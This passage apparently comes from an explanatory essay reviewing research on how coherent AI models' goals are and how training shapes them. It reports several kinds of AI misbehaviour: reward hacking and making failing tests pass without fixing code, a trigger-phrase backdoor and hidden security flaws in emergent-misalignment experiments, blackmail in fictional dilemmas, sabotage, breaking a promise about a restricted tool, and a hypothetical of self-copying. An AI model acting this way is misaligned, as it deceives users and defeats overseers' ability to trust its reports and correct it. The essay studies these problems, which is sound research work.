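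The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so it is unclear what the coherence ranking measures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions. His instructions also combined several questions, such as how well one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A person with many goals that fit together could score low on the first and high on the second.

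Low coherence doesn't necessarily make a system harmless either. Jakub, in *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, replied that it is more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein had himself suggested that a system's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. In a hypothetical case, a system with a capability of 100 that uses only 40% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 40, compared with 8 for a system with a capability of 10 that uses 80% coherently.

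### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

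Suppose two systems should each set a valve to 100.

| System | Settings, each chosen half the time | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 104 and 106 | 105 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 0.04 |
| B | 96 and 106 | 101 | 1 | 25 | 26 | 0.96 |

Both systems miss by 4 half the time and by 6 the other half, so their total error is the same. But system A always opens the valve too far, as it would if it were aiming at 105, while system B sometimes opens it too far and sometimes not far enough.

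Hägele and colleagues used a probability-based version of this split for multiple-choice questions. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. These models reason in writing before they answer, so the researchers could also measure how long that reasoning was.

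Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the software task, with the number of actions. Harder questions usually get longer reasoning, but the pattern also held across different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but natural differences in length had a much larger effect.

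Model size had less consistent effects. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or somewhat more incoherent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

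### The dispute over what the measure means

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation of the result on reasoning length. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make several look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

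Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object to how the multiple-choice measure treats a model that is usually right. If the model's most common answer is correct, its bias is almost zero, so nearly all its error counts as variance, even if it rarely errs. They ran Hägele and colleagues' code on invented answers. A model that gave the right answer eight times out of nine scored 1.0, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scored 0.125.

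This can make larger models look more incoherent even if their answers vary less. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer on 30 questions, and it answers each of 20 others wrong twice in ten attempts. That makes 300 consistent errors and 40 occasional ones, so its score is about 40/340, or 0.12. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer on only two questions and answers each of ten others wrong twice. That makes 20 consistent errors and 20 occasional ones, so its score is about 0.5, although it makes half as many occasional errors.

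Graham and colleagues re-scored the original data for three families of open models with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. Hägele and colleagues had noted that a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence. Their measure covers only the errors that remain, so it can't be used to judge how consistent a model is overall. Both groups used data from older models, and neither has applied the measure to the newest ones.

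The more heated argument is about danger. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why anyone should conclude that it won't coherently pursue goals contrary to people's interests. The "Hot Mess" tests have known right answers and give a model little chance to pursue a hidden aim. If a model made random slips in an exam but would copy itself to another computer whenever it could, its exam score would reflect only the slips.

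According to the same critique, the measure does not distinguish lack of ability from lack of intent. The smallest networks in the curved-surface experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the path to the lowest point, which does not mean they were aiming somewhere else. Under the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

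One of the researchers replied that a large variance share would still be reassuring. If a model pursues an aim nobody trained it to pursue, high variance suggests that the aim differs between copies and over time. A model that deceived people to reach one fixed outcome would show up as biased. He also pointed out that developers work to reduce total error and pay little attention to how it divides into bias and variance, so knowing what the remaining failures will look like is useful. He found the distinction about ability unclear, since inability can itself produce a steady tendency.

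The reply holds only if the tests include situations in which the hidden aim would change the answer. The critics seem to be right about ability, and changing the conditions could show whether a network lacks the ability or has a different aim. If it went to the right point once it had help with the arithmetic, it had lacked the ability, but if it used the help to reach a different point more accurately, that would be evidence of a different aim.

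After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post to refer more often to incoherence in errors and to describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They still suggest that future failures may look "more like industrial accidents" than the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. They make an exception for badly chosen training goals, because a capable model would pursue those consistently.

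Even without the dispute, high variance is only indirect evidence for a patchwork of policies. A policy triggered by a cue should produce much the same response each time the cue appears, so a patchwork predicts variation between situations more than variation within one. Most of Hägele and colleagues' tests measured variation within a single task. For GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the worked examples shown before each question, which mixes the two kinds of variation.

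### Contradictions in newer models

Graham and colleagues tested scatter and cues separately on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 clear questions that were either serious or had an obvious answer, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that one agent could not sincerely hold at once. A model would score 1 if it always took the same position and 2 if it split evenly between two. The 16 models that had no extra narrow training averaged 1.06, and each took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

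They then asked 20 questions, most of them factual, in three versions, one neutral and two with an irrelevant cue, such as a threat or the offer of a tip. Each of the 16 models took the same position in all three versions on at least 17 questions. Where answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was between answers to the same version.

These results are evidence against a simple version of the many-policies view, in which any stray cue triggers a different policy. But Graham and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which contradictions are hard to excuse, and developers train models to answer many such questions in a set way. The researchers warn that a low score doesn't show that a model is coherent. Models given narrow extra training, for example on insecure code, contradicted themselves much more.

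### Whether models' preferences fit together

Experiments on models' preferences challenge Heylighen's claim that models have no goals of their own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and they saw each pair in both orders.

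They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving one half. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

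Utility functions fit the models' preferences better as the models became more capable. A model that chose at random between each pair would have a circular preference in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the figure was below 1%. Simple readouts from the models' internal activity also predicted the fitted utilities, more accurately in larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

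Some of these preferences were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's choices implying that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, so a consistent pattern of choices can conflict with what a model states. Graham and colleagues report a study by Khan and colleagues in which GPT-4o chose a neutral option every time one was available. Some of the apparent preferences may therefore come from requiring the model to pick a lettered answer.

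In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, up to GPT-5.4, carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences.

Ajayi and colleagues tested preferences more strictly by editing the options. They took 100 outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. As an outcome improves, a model should never become less likely to choose it. Models passed this test in 59.5% of cases on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed in 80.1%. The models could tell which versions were better, since they put two versions of the same outcome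 in the right order about 97% of the time.

This conflicts less with Mazeika and colleagues' results than it may seem to. A set of seven versions passes only if all six steps between them go the right way. If each step did so 92% of the time, independently of the others, the whole set would pass about 0.92⁶, or 61%, of the time. One utility function can therefore fit most choices well and still fail on many small changes. But models were much less consistent about religion and personal freedom than about saving lives and species, which would be odd if the failures came only from random error.

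Larger models weren't always more coherent in this test. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini passed 54.1% of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 only 41.3%. Reasoning made their choices more consistent, raising the pass rates to 74.3% and 58.6%. Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with more scattered errors. The two results are compatible because this test compared models with and without reasoning, while the other finding concerns how long a model reasons on a given question.

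Small changes in the question can also change the answer. Röttger and colleagues, whose work Graham and colleagues review, found that models answered political questionnaires differently when they could reply in their own words. Trhlik and colleagues (2026) found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its task. Models are also inconsistent when they judge what someone else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as how much a person would pay for an item, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

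A preference might also be stable without affecting the model's other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and used them to predict held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries and other pieces for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is about chance. Telling the models directly how important it was to do well improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

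This counts against the idea that the fitted utilities act as general motives. But the equal quality may come from training, since developers train models to do good work for everybody, much as a conscientious translator works equally well for a client she likes and one she merely tolerates. The models did produce worse work when winning would fund something harmful than when the competition had no sponsor.

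### Keeping to an assigned goal

In everyday use, a model's goal usually comes from its instructions, so one test of consistency is whether it keeps to that goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit. Over 30 steps, messages from stakeholders urged them to invest in environmentally friendly companies instead. The researchers measured drift as roughly the fraction of the money invested in the wrong companies. The older GPT-4o mini drifted, but seven newer models and variants showed essentially no drift.

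The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, giving them its record of messages and trades. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently succeeded. In a simulated emergency room, where the models had to put patients in order, most recovered from the same kind of handover, so inherited drift depends heavily on the setting.

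Another of their experiments resembles the tests of whether an animal is acting on a goal or a habit. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 usually switched too, much as people in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment pressed the new keys when they had time to think.

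Unlike a rat acting from habit, the model could read its old behaviour in the text it was given. It could treat its earlier trades as evidence of what the user wanted, which would be a mistake about the goal rather than a failure to act on it. Menon and colleagues found that clearer instructions reduced drift in some models, notably GPT-5 mini, which fits this explanation. The explanation fits less well for the models that identified the right goal and still kept some of the old shares.

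The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Testing their successors the same way would show whether newer models also return to the assigned goal after taking over from a model that has drifted.

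## How training shapes goals in AI systems

Once a language model can predict text, developers shape much of its behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the good attempts rather than writing a goal into the network, so it could strengthen a general aim of scoring well or a trick that works on one kind of task.

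### Shard theory

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that reward, in people as well as machines, builds many separate influences on behaviour, which they called shards. Past rewards form each shard, and particular contexts activate it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough smiles, thinking of the friend pushes the person towards another visit.

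On this view, reward shapes behaviour without becoming its goal. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an account based on Turner's example of an AI that has learned to grab whatever looks like trash near the middle of its view. The AI can do this without representing reward. Pope and Turner think shards can also become sophisticated enough to favour plans, such as a holiday with a friend, so a shard may be closer to a subagent than to a simple policy.

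ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, objects that this account fits conditioning well but leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make learned values less local. For example, a woman who discovers that her friend has been stealing from her may all at once stop wanting to visit, call or joke with him, without unlearning each response separately. The Brelands' pigs are also a problem for the account, because Pope and Turner give genes only an indirect role in values, yet the pigs rooted more and more at coins they had to carry to earn food.

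In an early test in 2023, Turner and several collaborators studied a small network that another group had trained to steer a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner's group found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity of these channels. They concluded that the network had several goals that depended on context.

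In the maze, training never separated the cheese from the corner, so going toward either earned the same reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had found a similar result in a game where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. The trained agent ran right even when the coin was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often. The maze agent's two goals may therefore be a result of ambiguous training, and slightly more varied training might have left it with one.

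### The argument for one general goal

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training on sufficiently varied tasks favours networks that search for ways to achieve an objective. Separate rules for each task take up more of the network as tasks are added, whereas one objective and one search procedure can cover them all, just as the driver's single goal of getting home covered the routes used before and after the new bridge opened.

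If training gives a model a single goal, a high score is a natural candidate, because pursuing it earns reward in every training environment. A model with any other goal will sometimes lose reward by pursuing it, and training will then weaken that goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds such reward-seeking plausible should take several related motives just as seriously, because training would favour them for similar reasons.

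Turner answers that training can strengthen only computations that occur. If a model never considers its score, rewards can't reinforce that consideration. Geodesic, a research group, makes a related point with a toy model in which the solution a network learns depends on the strategies it starts with, and strategies that are ahead early increase their lead. The argument from compactness describes the best solution training could reach, while shard theory describes the route training takes. In practice, their predictions differ only if training stops, or runs out of mistakes to correct, before reaching that solution.

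### Narrow training that spread

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant added security flaws to the code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

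In one control, the examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. That model didn't become malicious, so the code itself can't explain the spread. The spread seems to depend on what kind of assistant would write such code, since hiding a flaw from a trusting user suggests bad intentions, unlike supplying a teaching example.

A separate group, including Anna Soligo and Edward Turner, later got the same effect with bad medical advice, even in very small models. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects, and this narrow solution was less efficient than the general one. That is some of the best evidence for the compactness argument. OpenAI researchers found that an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" drove the effect, and that training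 on a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo the effect.

Yet Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The model gave malicious answers on other subjects too, but only with the phrase. One network therefore had two patterns of behavior, and the phrase determined which one it showed. A few broad policies describe this model better than a single set of goals.

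### Following the grader

Models can also learn to cheat during ordinary training, for example by making a failing test pass without fixing the code. This doesn't necessarily mean that they care about the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might have learned to skip difficult tests as a fixed habit, without reasoning about what the grader rewards. The paper calls a model reward-seeking only if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

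They tested for this by changing the beliefs, much as experimenters change the value of a rat's food. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python, and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

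grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority does

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If reading about comprehensions simply made them more salient to the model, it would use them at similar rates in both copies, and the gap would be near zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that had no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to widen as training went on. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the gap stayed small and changed less, so the later versions had not just become more obedient in general.

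The late version's honesty also came to depend on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or completion at any cost. This made little difference to the early version. In a check on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, the gap on comprehensions rose as expected, from 33 points in an unmodified open model, gpt-oss-120b, to 86 points in the cheating version. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which had taken up cheating less strongly.

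These results suggest that a single motive came to influence both coding style and honesty, as the argument for one general goal predicts. They don't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the definition is meant to cover both cases. Reward-seeking also makes the unified and patchwork accounts harder to tell apart. Because graders reward different things, a model whose only goal is to please them could look like a collection of unrelated policies to an observer who didn't know what it believed about each grader.

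The trend may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking. The results could differ because one training run was longer or more varied, or because the models already differed before the runs began.

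### Training that stayed local

Safety training often generalises less widely than training on insecure code did. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat in real coding environments also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in tests that resembled chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. In the second case, the model still cheated but did not develop the other misbehaviour.

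*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, compares several ways of improving older Claude models. The main test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could do something harmful, such as blackmail someone. Training on cases close to the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while doing little to reduce it.

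Training a model on the reasons for good behavior worked better than training it on the behavior alone. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, the model's blackmail rate fell from 22% to 15% after training on good responses, and to 3% when the same responses included ethical deliberation. Other training examples showed the model advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these examples improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test. Stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, also improved alignment, although they were very different from the tests.

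Teaching reasons may have carried over to new situations because a reason such as "this would betray someone's trust" applies to blackmail, falsified records and broken promises. But the advice and the documents may also have covered a wider range of situations than the test-like cases, which could also explain the result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train one model on varied examples without reasons and another on narrow examples with reasons.

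Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI has had more success by rewarding traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields the training had not covered, and the gains persisted when testers tried to provoke bad behaviour.

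### How a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They checked it on several training set-ups and models. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

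The simplest case of such selection needs only one step of training and one trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it follows an equation George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let *s* be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which the training step changes that answer's probability. Then

change in how common the trait is = average of (ω × s) − average of s

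The averages are over the answers the model gave before the step. Since ω averages 1, the right-hand side is the covariance of ω and *s*. It is positive if training tends to favour answers that happen to have the trait.

Take a model whose answers sometimes agree with the user's opinion, and a grader that rewards only correct answers.

| Answer | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
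| Agrees, correct | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Agrees, wrong | 10% | 0.7 | 7% |
| Disagrees, correct | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Disagrees, wrong | 30% | 0.7 | 21% |

Agreement rises from 40% to 43%, although the grader never rewarded it, because answers that agreed were correct more often than the others. If the two groups had been correct equally often, agreement would have stayed at 40%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", and the grader rewarded only correctness. After 100 updates, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion on a fixed set of test questions. The equation closely tracked this change throughout training. The trait, following suggestions, helped the models earn reward rather than merely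 accompanying correct answers, since copying a suggestion that is usually right is a good way to score, especially for a model this small.

Variety in training environments matters because a trick gains strength only where it works. In a simple example, twelve rounds of training are divided equally among some number of environments. Each environment has a trick that works only there, and one general strategy works in all of them. In every round, whatever works doubles in strength compared with behaviour that earns nothing. Each trick starts at a strength of 1, and the general strategy starts at 0.01 because the model seldom uses it at first. The general strategy ends at 0.01 × 2¹², or about 41, however the rounds are divided.

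| Environments | Rounds in each | Final strength of each trick | Share of choices made by the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4,096 | 1% |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 39% |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 72% |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 95% |

This depends on the general strategy carrying over fully from one environment to the next. If a round in another environment gave it only half a doubling, it would end at about 0.9 in the last row, compared with 2 for the trick, and would make only 31% of the choices. The example also lets the general strategy grow while a trick makes most of the choices. In real training, a strategy that the model rarely uses gets few chances to earn reward, so the starting point may matter even more.

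A more careful toy model in *Physics of RL* gives the same result. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for that reasoning to become dominant. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. Puria (2026) adds in *Puria's Shortform* that motives and skills both transfer more easily between similar domains. Strategies would then spread easily between two kinds of coding task, for example, but less easily from chat to agentic work, where chat-based safety training failed.

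### Whether variety explains the differences

Differences in how varied the training was could explain several of these results. OpenAI's training on many realistic situations generalized, while training on cases that imitated one test did not. But narrow training can also produce general motives. Training on insecure code is very narrow, yet it changed models' answers to questions about enslaving humanity.

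The toy models suggest a way around this. A model trained on insecure code has already learned from a wide variety of text, including many descriptions of malicious characters. The general pattern may already exist, in which case a little training is enough to bring it out. Betley describes such patterns as computations that particular contexts activate and that gain or lose influence through selection. This is close to shard theory, but it allows one pattern to cover a very wide range of contexts. In the table's terms, a general strategy that starts near 1 instead of 0.01 needs very little variety to win.

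This explanation could fit almost any result, because one can always say afterwards that a general pattern was or was not there. It would be more convincing if researchers measured the patterns first. Before training, they could estimate how often each of several models reasons about its grader. They could then give copies of each model the same amount of reinforcement learning on one, ten or a hundred kinds of task, and measure the grader gap in each copy. The explanation would be supported if the gap grew with the number of tasks, and grew sooner in models that had reasoned about graders more often at the start. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with a trigger phrase, because the insecure-code models showed that a motive can affect behavior on every topic and still depend on a cue.
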